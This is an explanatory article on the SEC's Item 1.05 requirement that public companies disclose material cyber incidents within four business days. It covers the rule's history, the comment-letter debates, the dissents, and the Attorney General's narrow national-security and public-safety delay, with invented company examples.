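# Delaying SEC disclosure of cyber incidents on national-security grounds

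## What must a public company disclose after a cyberattack, and when?

Public companies in the United States must tell investors about a serious cyberattack within days of concluding that it is serious. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, has required this of most of them since December 18, 2023. Companies report the attack under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a short public report. Item 1.05(c) lets a company file late if the Attorney General, who heads the US Department of Justice, finds that a public report would create a substantial risk to public safety or national security, and tells the SEC so in writing. The delay is limited, initially to at most 30 days, and the company must still file when it ends.

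### Form 8-K

The SEC uses the word registrant for a company that must file public reports with it. A US registrant files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. It uses Form 8-K to report events too important to wait for the next of these, such as a merger agreement, a bankruptcy or the sudden exit of a chief executive. Form 8-K has a numbered item for each kind of event, and since 2004 the standard filing deadline has been four business days.

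For years no item mentioned cyberattacks. SEC staff in 2011, and the Commission itself in 2018, issued guidance explaining that older duties, such as the duty to describe risks to the business, could cover them. Companies still disclosed breaches in different ways, some on Form 8-K, some in the next annual report, and some only in a press release. In the release that adopted the new rule, the SEC (2023) cited figures from the data firm Audit Analytics showing that in 2021 companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and then another 80 days (the median was 56) to disclose it. The SEC conceded that these figures do not measure how long companies waited once they knew that a breach was material. But it inferred that at least some disclosures came late, because some breaches were first disclosed in a quarterly or annual report, whose date has nothing to do with the breach. Until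 a breach is disclosed, the share price does not reflect it, and employees or the attackers themselves can profit from what they know.

The SEC adopted Item 1.05 on July 26, 2023. Most companies had to comply from December 18, 2023. Smaller reporting companies, which the SEC defines by market value and revenue, had until June 15, 2024.

### When an incident is material

Item 1.05 applies to a "cybersecurity incident" that the company has determined to be material. An incident is an unauthorized occurrence on or through the company's information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. Customer data exposed by accident can qualify, even if no hacker was involved. The definition also covers systems that the company uses but does not own, such as a cloud provider's, because otherwise a company could escape the rule by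 contracting out its computing. A series of related intrusions can count as one incident, even if each would be trivial alone.

The disclosure requirement covers only material incidents. The SEC declined to write a special definition of materiality for cyberattacks, so the general test of US securities law applies. The Supreme Court set out that test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and used it again in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A fact is material if reasonable shareholders would be substantially likely to see it as important when making an investment decision, or if knowing it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. Doubtful cases are resolved in favor of investors.

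The materiality test has no dollar threshold. Some commenters on the draft rule asked for one, such as a set percentage of revenue, but the SEC refused because an attack can do serious damage without crossing a financial threshold. A company has to weigh lost sales and repair bills, but also harm to its reputation and customer relationships, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. The theft of designs may cause no loss this quarter but a large one later, and the company can judge the theft material before the loss occurs. Because these effects differ between companies, an attack on a shared supplier may be reportable for some of its customers and not for others.

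A company that pays a ransom and gets its data back before it has assessed whether the incident is material must still make that assessment, according to the SEC staff's answers on Form 8-K (SEC, 2017, last updated June 2024). It cannot treat the incident as immaterial merely because the attack is over, and an insurer's reimbursement of the ransom does not necessarily make it immaterial either.

Disclosure depends on whether an attack matters to investors, which is separate from whether it endangers the public. If a foreign intelligence service gains a foothold in a minor subsidiary of a large industrial group, the government may be alarmed while a reasonable shareholder would hardly care. Item 1.05 would then require no filing, so there would be no disclosure to delay.

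### The four-day clock

The four business days run from the company's determination that the incident is material, not from its discovery of the attack. The SEC expected that in most cases a company would have to gather facts first and could not decide on the day of discovery. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a law firm's guide, counts the first business day after the triggering event, here the determination, as day one. If no federal holiday falls in between, a company that makes its determination on a Monday must report by Friday, and one that makes it on a Wednesday must report by the following Tuesday.

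Because the filing deadline runs from a company's own determination that an incident is material, the company has a reason to delay that determination. Instruction 1 to Item 1.05 therefore requires companies to make it "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident." The 2022 proposal had said "as soon as reasonably practicable," but the SEC changed the wording after companies objected that they would have to judge before they knew enough. The SEC said it would be unreasonable, for example, for a board committee responsible for the decision to put off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or for a company to rewrite its incident-response policy to lengthen the deadlines for assessing how severe an attack is.

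Incomplete information does not by itself justify delaying a decision on whether an incident is material. If intruders reached a company's "crown jewels" systems or took large quantities of particularly important data, the company may know enough to call the incident material while it is still investigating. Warning other firms or the government about an attack does not by itself trigger the disclosure deadline, so a company can share what it knows early.

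The SEC sets no number of days after which delay becomes unreasonable, and it accepts that a company shows good faith by following its normal internal practices. A company that files several weeks after discovering an attack may well be acting lawfully.

The SEC was also fairly lenient about lateness. A company that files its Item 1.05 report late does not lose the use of Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities, and failing to file does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule. The SEC was stricter about content, treating the report as "filed" rather than "furnished," which exposes the company to liability for misleading statements under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act.

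The rule as adopted allows one delay besides the Attorney General's. Telecommunications carriers are subject to a Federal Communications Commission rule that required them to wait seven business days after notifying the Secret Service and the FBI before disclosing a breach of customer data. Item 1.05(d) lets them delay the Form 8-K for the same period if they notify the SEC.

### What the filing contains

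Under Item 1.05(a), the company must describe the material aspects of the incident's "nature, scope, and timing." It must also describe any material impact the incident has had, or is reasonably likely to have, on the company, including its finances and operating results.

The March 2022 proposal would also have required companies to state whether the attack was still going on, whether anyone had stolen, altered or used data, and whether the company had repaired the damage. Commenters objected that these details would help attackers, and the SEC dropped all three as separate requirements. A company may still have to disclose data theft, but only if the theft is a material aspect of the incident.

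Instruction 4 also lets a company omit technical details about its planned response, defenses, networks and possible weak points if disclosing them would "impede the registrant's response or remediation of the incident." The company cannot use this exception to conceal the incident or its effect on the business.

Often a company will not yet know the full effect of an attack when the report is due. Instruction 2 requires it to say so, and then to amend the report within four business days of determining or obtaining the missing information. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024) points out that some attacks are so significant that a company can judge them material before it has any estimate of their impact. In the view of Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which oversees company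 filings, such a company should file on time and describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack, leaving the impact for an amendment.

A compliant report can be very short. An invented company, Larkfield Logistics, might file this:

> **Item 1.05 Material Cybersecurity Incidents.** On March 2, 2026, Larkfield Logistics, Inc. detected unauthorized access to some of its information systems. The company took the affected systems offline, which halted order processing at its warehouses for six days. On March 11, 2026, the company determined that the incident was material. The company expects the interruption to reduce first-quarter revenue but has not yet determined the amount. It will amend this report when it determines the amount.

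Larkfield determined that the attack was material on a Wednesday, nine days after discovering it, and so had until Tuesday, March 17, to file its report. The report does not disclose who the intruder was, what flaw let the intruder in, whether Larkfield paid a ransom, or whether it has finished clearing its systems. If the intruder had taken the records of all Larkfield's customers, and that theft was material, the report would be deficient for leaving it out. Otherwise, the report's five sentences are probably enough.

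Another criminal group could use little of what Larkfield discloses. The original intruder would learn that Larkfield has noticed the break-in, and Instruction 4 cannot prevent that, because investors are entitled to know that the incident happened. If disclosing even that would be dangerous, the rule allows a delay but not an exemption.

Although the public report is brief, Item 1.05 does not bar a company from telling its business partners more about an attack. Some companies had read the rule as forbidding them to discuss privately anything beyond what the filing contained, and Gerding (2024) wrote *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents* to correct that misreading.

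### Item 1.05, Item 8.01 and Form 6-K

Companies can also report a cyberattack under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which is for events that a company chooses to disclose. In the first months of the new rule, many used Item 1.05 for these voluntary reports instead. *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024), a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, observed that many of the Item 1.05 reports filed in the first five months included a statement that the company had not yet found the incident material. Cautious lawyers may have preferred to file too early rather than too late. As a result, an Item 1.05 heading no longer gave investors much information.

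In his May 2024 statement, Gerding asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had determined to be material. If they chose to disclose an incident they had judged immaterial or had not yet assessed, he asked them to use another item, such as 8.01. A company that discloses an incident before assessing it must still determine without unreasonable delay whether it is material. If it is, the company must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that determination. The statement is staff advice without legal force, but companies seem to have followed it. In *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), the law firm Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, of which 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05.

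The law firm's count of fifteen is far below the roughly 200 Item 1.05 reports a year that the SEC assumed when it estimated the rule's paperwork. The count ran only to early 2025, but that cannot explain so large a gap. A company needs the Attorney General's permission only to delay a report that Item 1.05 requires, so few companies are ever in a position to use the delay.

Foreign companies with securities registered in the United States mostly report on different forms. The SEC added "material cybersecurity incident" to the matters they report on Form 6-K. A foreign company furnishes that form when it discloses such an incident in another country, to a stock exchange or to its security holders, so the timing depends on that disclosure and there is no separate four-day deadline. In April 2026 five financial-industry trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly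 (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). In their letter, they also asked for matching changes to Form 6-K (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026).

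## Why did the SEC allow a delay, and why such a narrow one?

The SEC's first draft of Item 1.05 did not let companies delay dangerous disclosures. The SEC added a delay after commenters asked in more than fifty letters for an exception for police investigations, national security or public safety. It kept the exception narrow partly because it had already removed from the filing most of the details that could help an attacker, and partly because it believed that investors lose money while a company stays silent and that other people can profit from the silence.

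### The 2022 proposal

The SEC voted 3–1 in March 2022 to propose the rule, as Tonkovic reported in *SEC proposes to mandate cybersecurity disclosures by public companies* (2022). Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2022), did not let a company delay its report because of an ongoing investigation, whether its own or the police's. The SEC reasoned that investigations can be long and vary widely in length, so tying disclosure to them would make it late and inconsistent. It acknowledged that a delay could help the police catch the attackers and prevent further attacks, but thought that "on balance" investors' need for prompt information mattered more.

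The SEC had consulted law enforcement on the proposal. In his statement on it, Gensler (2022), then the SEC's chair, thanked the Justice Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's civilian cyber-defense agency, for their input.

The idea of giving the decision to the Attorney General came from the SEC. In its 2022 proposal, the SEC asked the public whether companies should be able to delay disclosure if the Attorney General requested it after determining in writing that a delay was "in the interest of national security." The final rule added public safety as a second ground but set a stricter test. The Attorney General must find that disclosure poses a substantial risk, not just that a delay would serve national security.

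### What commenters feared

Most of the more than 150 comment letters the SEC received dealt mainly with incident disclosure. Many commenters warned that intruders would learn from a public filing that the company had found the break-in, and would then be harder to remove. Others feared that once a filing revealed a weakness, new attackers could exploit it at the same company or at others that shared it, and that a weakness in a widely used supplier's systems could expose many companies at once.

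Publicity could also harm investigations. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton wrote that when the police were pursuing a genuine investigation, a delay might be "critical to its success." The Aerospace Industries Association said that a filing could alert hostile actors that a company had discovered them when defense and intelligence agencies wanted to keep that secret. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, said that utilities hold confidential threat information from the FBI and the National Security Agency that they might be unable to disclose.

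These requests came from investors and regulators as well as companies. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, supported Item 1.05 as proposed and still asked for an exception of this kind. So did the association of state securities regulators.

In response, the SEC removed from the required filing the details that commenters thought most useful to attackers, such as whether the company had repaired the damage. A company still had to describe the material aspects of the attack's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact on the business. The SEC accepted a "residual risk" that disclosing even the existence of an attack could tip off an intruder, but thought investors' need for the information justified it. It noted that some companies already disclosed attacks that were still under way. On this reasoning, a delay is necessary only where even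 a sparse filing would endanger the country or the public. The Justice Department later described categories of such cases.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected in *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* that neither change removes the danger of publicizing an attack the company has not yet contained. That is true, and the SEC had little evidence on how large the danger is. It cited one study that found no significant link between how specific a company's cybersecurity disclosures were and whether it later suffered an incident. But that study concerned general descriptions of risk, which are much less useful to an attacker than news of an ongoing attack.

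### The alternatives the SEC rejected

About two dozen letters, including those from Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, asked the SEC to let companies wait until they had contained the attack or repaired the damage. The security company Rapid7 proposed a fairly strict version, in which a company could delay only while it was actively containing the attack and reasonably believed it could finish in good time. In Rapid7's experience, companies can contain and mitigate the vast majority of incidents within 30 days.

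The SEC replied that waiting was unnecessary because the shortened filing would not contain the kind of detail that attackers can exploit. It did not discuss Rapid7's conditions separately. Another objection to waiting is that the companies in the deepest trouble would take longest to contain the attack and so would be the last to tell their investors.

Other commenters wanted companies to judge the harm themselves. Microsoft asked that companies be able to "manage the timing" of disclosure when early publication would do greater harm to the company, its investors or the wider digital system. The law firm Wilson Sonsini would have left the choice to board members. The SEC did not answer these proposals separately, but its economic analysis contains a reason to leave the decision to the Attorney General, who has no stake in the company's share price. Managers may be reluctant to release news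 that they expect to lower that price, and a company may consider only the harms and benefits to itself.

A committee of the American Bar Association wanted an exception whenever law enforcement believed that disclosure would hinder its efforts to identify or capture the attacker. Some commenters wanted to include state police, and the Canadian Bankers Association wanted to include any competent national, state or local authority, even outside the United States. The SEC answered that "national security or public safety" was broad enough to cover significant harms. It did not explain why hindering a criminal investigation should not be enough by itself. The main difficulty is probably that almost every deliberate intrusion is a crime, so an exception for investigations could have covered a large share of all filings.

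Several commenters doubted that the Attorney General was the right official to decide on delays. Wilson Sonsini said that companies under attack often call CISA first, and the Defense Department would care most about an attack on a defense contractor. A group of banking associations wanted the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators to be able to certify that disclosure would threaten a bank or the financial system. The SEC wanted a single point of contact to administer the rule. Other agencies can still ask the Attorney General to make a delay determination, but they cannot make one themselves.

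A few letters, including one from the Society for Corporate Governance, proposed that companies report to the SEC on time but confidentially, with the report becoming public when the investigation ended. The SEC described this idea but did not answer it directly. A confidential report would not have corrected the share price, which was the SEC's main concern, but it would have created a dated record of what the company knew, which would have made the delay harder to misuse.

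### What late disclosure costs investors

The SEC supported its case for prompt disclosure with research on share prices and on trading by people who knew of an attack before the public did.

The SEC's main evidence on how share prices react when companies announce cyberattacks was a 2021 study by Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues. They measured abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual movement and its expected movement given the rest of the market. Over the three days after an announcement, the average abnormal return was −0.84 percent, or about $495 million of market value per attack. That is a loss of about $84 for an investor who bought $10,000 of such shares just before the announcement.

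The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, replied that a move of 0.8 percent is unremarkable for a share that typically moves 1 percent. The SEC answered that the figure already excludes ordinary movements in similar shares. That is fair, but an average drop this small still means many individual announcements barely move the price. A 2003 study by Katherine Campbell and colleagues, which the SEC also cited, found a strong negative reaction when attackers reached confidential data and no significant reaction otherwise. In a 2016 review, Georgios Spanos and Lefteris Angelis reported that 75.6 percent of the studies they examined found a statistically significant effect on share prices.

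The SEC's main source on informed trading was *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019), which compared hacked companies with a matched sample of companies that had not suffered a breach. It found that, before the breaches became public, trading volume and the number of outstanding contracts were both abnormal for the hacked companies' put options, which gain value when a share falls.

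Mitts and Talley drew attention to traders who work with hackers. Unlike an ordinary trader who spots bad news early, a hacker who bets against a company and then breaks into it causes the bad news. If such bets pay, hackers have a reason to attack more companies.

Company insiders seem to benefit too. According to Mondaq's *Data Regarding Insider Trading Ahead of Cyber Breach Announcements*, Zhaoxin Lin and colleagues studied 258 breaches that companies announced from 2011 to 2016. Insiders who had no established trading program and sold shortly before an announcement avoided significant losses.

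### Does the evidence support four days?

These studies give good reason to make companies disclose sooner than they used to, but they don't show that the limit should be four business days, because none of them compares a four-day deadline with one of ten or thirty days. Kamiya and colleagues measured the fall in share price when the news came out, and a similar fall might have followed whether the company had waited four days or forty. The longer a company waits, the more people trade at the wrong price, but when an uninformed buyer pays too much, the seller gains. Ordinary investors lose more clearly when they trade against people who know about the attack.

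A four-day limit can prevent only part of that trading. *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019) found two patterns of informed trading, which began about three months and about nine months before companies announced their breaches. In 2021, companies took about four months on average to discover and disclose a breach, according to Audit Analytics. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but trading that starts nine months ahead probably often starts before the company has discovered the breach, and therefore before the four-day period begins.

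The SEC conceded that it could not estimate how much mispricing the rule would prevent. It took the four-day deadline from the other items on Form 8-K. Some commenters asked for five business days, one for fifteen, and a few for 30 days, the earliest deadline in any state's breach law according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Several preferred disclosure in quarterly and annual reports. The SEC objected that companies would then report a material attack identified early in a quarter at about the same time as one identified at the end.

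The SEC argued against a modest extension on the grounds that a company would already have most of the necessary information by the time it determined that an attack was material. That makes four days workable, but it does not show that fifteen would be harmful.

A fixed deadline may help some attackers. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, warned that if disclosure dates became more predictable, hackers could time their bets against a company's shares more accurately. The SEC doubted that hackers could predict the dates well, but it agreed that the rule would be less beneficial if they could.

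The evidence is no more precise about how long an exception should last. The SEC gave no calculation for limiting the first delay to 30 days, or the total delay without an exemptive order to 120. It explained only that the last 60 of those days are available for national security but not public safety because it considers national security concerns "relatively more critical."

A long delay also weakens one of the SEC's reasons for not banning insiders from trading before disclosure. Joshua Mitts, who co-wrote the options study, had asked for a ban covering the period between the materiality determination and the disclosure. The SEC declined, partly because that period would be so short. A delay can extend it to months, although ordinary insider-trading law still applies.

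Perhaps the best argument for a narrow exception is that frequent delays would hurt companies that have nothing to disclose. When disclosure was largely voluntary, investors could not tell whether a silent company was safe or was hiding an attack. Under Item 1.05, the SEC reasoned, silence means that the company has not known of a material incident for more than four business days, "barring extraordinary circumstances." Investors who can rely on that should demand a smaller discount on the company's shares. If delays were common, investors could no longer rely on silence, and they would demand a larger discount even from companies that had suffered no attack.

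### Delays in other breach laws

Other American breach rules make it easier to delay notice. They mostly require notice to the people whose data was exposed, whereas Item 1.05 requires notice to investors.

| Rule | Who can delay notice | Ground | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05(c) | The Attorney General | Substantial risk to national security or public safety | Up to 30 days, then up to 30 more, then up to 60 more for national security only |
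| Federal health-privacy rule | A law enforcement official | Harm to a criminal investigation or national security | The period the official specifies in writing |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule for telecom carriers, as of 2023 | Automatic at first; the FBI or Secret Service can extend it | For an extension, harm to a criminal investigation or national security | Seven business days, then as the agency directs |
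| Many state breach laws | Law enforcement | Harm to a civil or criminal investigation | Varies |

The SEC reviewed the federal rules that commenters had raised and found that only the FCC's conflicted with its own. The FCC's waiting period could have kept a carrier from filing its Form 8-K on time. Item 1.05(d) removes that conflict, but if the FBI or the Secret Service orders a longer delay, Item 1.05(d) does not cover it and the agency must go to the Attorney General. In January 2023, the FCC had already proposed abolishing the waiting period, which would eliminate the conflict that Item 1.05(d) addresses.

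The SEC saw no conflict between its rule and the health-privacy rule, which normally gives a company up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify patients. If an official makes a written request for a delay, the company must hold back its notices to patients, the media and the Department of Health and Human Services. The SEC reasoned that the health-privacy rule does not forbid other announcements. Peirce (2023), in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, replied that patients and journalists can read a Form 8-K. The SEC was right that a company can obey both rules, but obeying the SEC's rule could still defeat the purpose of the official's request, as Peirce argued.

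State law raises the same problem. Arnold & Porter, in *SEC Proposes to Expand Public Companies’ Cybersecurity Disclosure Obligations* (2022), called the proposal's lack of a delay for investigations a notable difference from state statutes. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq (2022) predicted that the proposal would "dramatically alter" how companies use law-enforcement delays when responding to an attack. Under the final rule, if the police ask a company to delay notifying its customers, state law may allow it to wait, but it must still file its Form 8-K unless the Attorney General intervenes. State delays also tend to be informal. Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote that in its experience law enforcement agencies "seldom (if ever)" put their instructions in writing, and doubted that they would do so within four business days.

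Congress took a different approach in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which the President signed six days after the SEC proposed its rule. Once CISA adopts the necessary rules, companies in critical sectors will have to report serious incidents to it within 72 hours. CISA may share the reported information with other agencies but can publish it only in anonymized form. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *U.S. Chamber Raises Concern with Impact, Overreach of New SEC Cybersecurity Rule* (2023) that the SEC's rule "sharply diverges" from this policy of confidentiality. The SEC answered that confidential reports help the government respond to attacks but do not help investors.

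### The 2023 dissents

The SEC voted 3–2 to adopt the final rule, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reported. Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented. Both objected to the whole rule, including its requirements on how companies describe their cybersecurity management, and thought the delay was too limited.

Peirce doubted the delay would work in practice. Getting the Attorney General's approval within four days would be "quite a feat," she wrote, and a company that managed it would gain only 30 days at first. She asked what assurance the SEC had that the Attorney General could act in time. The SEC and the Justice Department had agreed on a process for communicating the Attorney General's decisions promptly, but the rule sets no deadline for making them. Peirce also thought the SEC should sometimes defer to agencies that protect national security, public safety and critical infrastructure.

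She also argued that the filings would help criminals. A successful attacker would learn when the company had discovered the attack and how much it knew. An estimate of the financial damage might suggest how large a ransom to demand, and each amendment would give the attacker an update. Other criminals would learn that the company was busy with an emergency. Investors might also overreact to a vague early report. The SEC's decision to require less detail addresses some of these concerns, but not the one about ransom, because a company must still describe the attack's material financial impact.

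In *Statement on the Final Rule*, Uyeda (2023) focused on the time limit, which he called "perplexing." He compared it with older SEC rules, which exempt companies from disclosing information that the government has classified to protect national defense or foreign policy. That exemption has no time limit, and companies can still use it for cyberattacks. The 120-day limit therefore matters for information that is dangerous but unclassified, and the SEC can extend that delay by exemptive order. Uyeda's comparison still has some merit, because a disclosure on day 121 can be just as harmful whether or not an agency has classified the information.

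Uyeda also questioned whether reasonable investors would want information that endangers national security or public safety. He pointed out that most investors own shares in many companies. If one company discloses an attack through widely used technology, investors may panic about every other company that uses it, and a shareholder could lose more across a portfolio than they gain from early news about one company. The SEC's concern about hackers and insiders still applies, because they can take money from diversified investors too. But Uyeda's argument suggests that when an attack exposes a weakness many companies share, investors may prefer that disclosure wait, at least until the supplier has fixed it.

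## When is disclosure itself dangerous enough to justify delay?

A cyberattack can endanger many people and still not qualify for a delay. Under its guidelines of December 12, 2023, the Department of Justice (2023) considers whether public disclosure of an incident threatens national security or public safety, not whether the incident itself does. Suppose attackers disable a large hospital company's computers and ambulances have to take patients farther away. The company must still file on time, because the attack threatens lives but a public report of it does not. The report may help patients and ambulance crews avoid the affected hospitals.

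In effect, the test compares the harm expected if the company files within four business days with the harm expected if it files some weeks later. Harm that the attackers will do in either case does not justify a delay, however serious it is.

### Why the Justice Department expects few delays

The Department expects few cases to justify delay, mainly because a company can typically describe an incident in terms general enough to be safe. Investors can usually judge how an attack affects the business without knowing which flaw the intruder used. The Department also said that disclosing an attack is less often a threat than the attack itself, and that in many circumstances prompt disclosure benefits public safety and national security as well as investors.

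Many federal contractors, particularly in defense, had hoped the exception would cover most incidents in their government work. Bourne and Snyder wrote in *For Limited Use Only* that the guidelines largely ended that hope, and that officials suggested in meetings with industry that companies could word most filings to avoid needing a delay. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright also concluded, in *Department of Justice Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determination Guidelines*, that the delay would in practice be unavailable for most incidents.

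A company can use general wording in its disclosure to hide how an intruder got in, but the disclosure still reveals that the company has noticed the intrusion. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers it good practice to keep every ongoing incident quiet until the company has contained it and closed off the attacker's way in. The SEC declined to allow this delay in general, but the Justice Department's guidelines allow it in some cases, where more is at stake than the company's own recovery.

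### Dangers a company can identify

The Department expects companies to recognize three kinds of danger without the government's help. It did not specify what would end each danger, but the answer usually follows from how the harm would occur.

A company can seek a delay if it reasonably suspects that the attacker used a technique for which there is no well-known mitigation. The typical case is a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a patch for it. If a filing draws other attackers to the flaw, they can use it against anyone who runs the same software. This can happen even if the filing doesn't name the flaw. If a company reports that intruders came in through its file-transfer system, and outsiders know which product it uses, skilled attackers can search that product for the flaw.

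The danger from a zero-day falls once users can protect themselves with a patch or some other measure. The guidelines refer to whether a mitigation is well known and reasonably available, not to how many users have applied it. Because many users install patches late, a delay could end while a good number of them are still vulnerable.

Delay may also be justified when the attack mainly affects a system on which the company holds sensitive government information, such as defense data or research done under a government contract. The company does not have to be running the system for the government. Classified information is a separate matter, because an older SEC rule already lets companies omit it. To justify delay, publication must also make the data or the system vulnerable to further attack. For example, a second intruder could learn from the disclosure that a weakly defended system contains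 missile designs. This reason for delay ends once the company has secured the system or moved the data elsewhere, even if the first intruder still has a copy.

Finally, disclosure may be dangerous while the company is repairing critical infrastructure or another critical system. An intruder who learns from a filing that the company knows about the break-in might install extra ways back in, or do damage before losing access. If the system controls a power grid, a failed repair could cause a blackout. The danger ends when the company has removed the intruder and restored the system.

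The guidelines do not define "critical infrastructure." *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023), the SEC's release in the Federal Register, cites a 2013 presidential directive that lists sixteen critical sectors, including financial services, information technology, and food and agriculture. A large share of public companies could claim to belong to one of these sectors, so the category is limited mainly by the requirement that disclosure would undermine the repairs.

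### Dangers the government is likelier to know about

A company often can't tell that its filing would interfere with secret government work. The guidelines therefore describe three situations in which a federal agency is likely to see the danger first. The agency can then recommend a delay if the company agrees.

One ground for delay is that disclosure would risk revealing a confidential source, national security information or sensitive law enforcement information. The Justice Department considers this risk higher when the company learned of the attack only because an agency warned it. If a filing shows that the company knows about a well-hidden intrusion, the attackers may suspect an informant in their group or realize that someone is reading their messages. The government could then lose the source, and an informant could be in physical danger.

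It is hard to say when disclosure stops endangering a source. The danger may end when an informant reaches safety, or when the attack becomes known in some other way that explains the company's knowledge. A source that stays in place for years could need protection for longer than any delay the Attorney General can allow without SEC action.

The second situation is a planned operation against the attackers, such as an arrest or the seizure of their servers or money. If the attackers learn from a filing that a victim has noticed them, they can flee, move the money or switch servers, and then continue their attacks. The danger ends when the authorities carry out the operation or abandon it.

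This category is narrower than the exception for criminal investigations that many commenters had wanted. The government must be ready to carry out, or know of, an operation to disrupt ongoing cyber activity that itself poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Department therefore considers how dangerous the attackers are here, in addition to its main question about disclosure. An open investigation with no operation expected would not qualify on this ground. It might still qualify as "law enforcement sensitive information," a phrase that the Department left undefined and that could cover much ordinary police work.

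The third situation is that the government is repairing critical infrastructure, or knows of such repairs elsewhere. The harm would arise in the same way as when a company does the repairs, but it can spread further. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has broken into eight water utilities and federal experts are removing it from them one by one. If the first utility reports the intrusion as soon as its own systems are clean, the intruder has time to make itself harder to remove from the other seven. The danger lasts until all eight are clean, so a company could have good reason to stay silent long after its own recovery.

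### Delaying only part of a filing

The Attorney General can find that only some of the required information is dangerous to disclose. In the Department of Justice's example, disclosing the timing of an incident would pose no substantial risk, but disclosing its nature or scope would. The company would then presumably have to report the timing within the usual four business days and could hold back the rest. If the delay continues, a later determination can cover less information than the first, so that more becomes public as the danger shrinks.

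Instruction 4 protects only the company's own response and repairs. A partial determination can also cover the material aspects of an attack and protect people outside the company.

Partial determinations work when a particular fact is dangerous to disclose, such as which product contains an unpatched flaw. They are little use when the danger is that the attacker will learn the company has discovered the attack, because even a one-sentence filing would reveal that. An obvious gap can also lead an experienced reader to guess that the government has asked the company to wait, for example if the company reports when an attack happened and what it cost but not what kind of attack it was.

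### Three invented cases

An employee of Harrowby Stores, a clothing chain, opens a phishing email. A criminal group encrypts the company's tills, copies the records of two million customers and demands a ransom. Every shop closes for four days, and Harrowby determines that the attack is material.

Harrowby would almost certainly not get a delay. The attackers know that Harrowby has noticed the attack, because they sent the ransom note. Other criminals would learn only that phishing works, and customers who read about the theft could watch for fraud. Commercial facilities are one of the sixteen critical sectors, but disclosing what the attackers already know would not undermine Harrowby's repairs. According to the SEC staff's answers, Harrowby would still have to file if it paid the ransom.

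The second company, Tessaly Software, sells a remote-access program to hospitals and water utilities. Intruders enter Tessaly's own network through a flaw in that program, and its engineers need two weeks to write a patch. Tessaly determines that the attack is material, mainly because customers may abandon the program when they hear about the flaw.

Tessaly has a strong case for a delay. The fact investors most need to know, that its main product has an unpatched flaw, would also be the most useful to attackers. General wording can't solve this, because a filing that left out the flaw would omit a material aspect of the attack. The Attorney General might let Tessaly withhold the nature of the attack for two or three weeks but require it to report the date and the disruption on time. But if news of any break-in at Tessaly would lead attackers to examine its software, the whole filing would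 have to wait.

The case for delay would be much weaker if customers could protect themselves by switching off one feature, because publicity would help them learn of this mitigation. Tessaly could also warn them privately, but a warning sent to thousands of customers might soon leak.

In the third case, the FBI tells Calderwick Payments that an extortion group has been copying its transaction records for weeks. Calderwick had not noticed. On a Monday it determines that the theft is material, so its report is due on Friday. Police in two countries plan to arrest the group's leaders and seize its servers the following Wednesday. The group is still attacking other companies, including hospitals.

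Here even the vaguest filing could ruin the operation, so a partial determination would not help. Delaying the whole filing by about a week would probably be enough, unless the FBI learned of the theft from an informant who still needed protection after the arrests. The FBI would have to raise the matter, because Calderwick is unlikely to know about the planned arrests. If the suspect were a former employee who had copied a customer list once and planned nothing more, the arrest would not justify a delay on this ground, since it would not disrupt any ongoing threat to the public.

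### What counts as a substantial risk?

Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department has defined "substantial risk." The guidelines describe categories of cases in which publication could cause harm, and then require that publication "thereby" pose a substantial risk. A company can therefore show that its case fits a category and still not know whether it qualifies for a delay.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that another attacker will find the flaw before the patch is ready, and Tessaly's filing would raise it to 15 percent. That increase might well be substantial if a successful attack could close a hospital, but it might not be if an attack would only cost some businesses money. The guidelines set no minimum probability or number of people at risk, and they don't specify whether economic damage can count as a threat to public safety.

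They also leave open whether the benefits of disclosure should offset its risks. Tessaly's filing might help attackers find the flaw, but it would also warn hospitals to watch for intruders. The Department acknowledged such benefits when it explained why it expected few delays, but did not include them in the test.

The standard of proof seems to vary with the reason for delay. Disclosure of a flaw with no patch poses a substantial risk if it "could lead to more incidents", but disclosure that might affect a planned arrest must pose a "demonstrable threat or impediment" to its success. The Department did not explain the difference. Perhaps the government knows its own operations well enough to demonstrate a threat to them, whereas a company can only guess how other attackers will use its filing.

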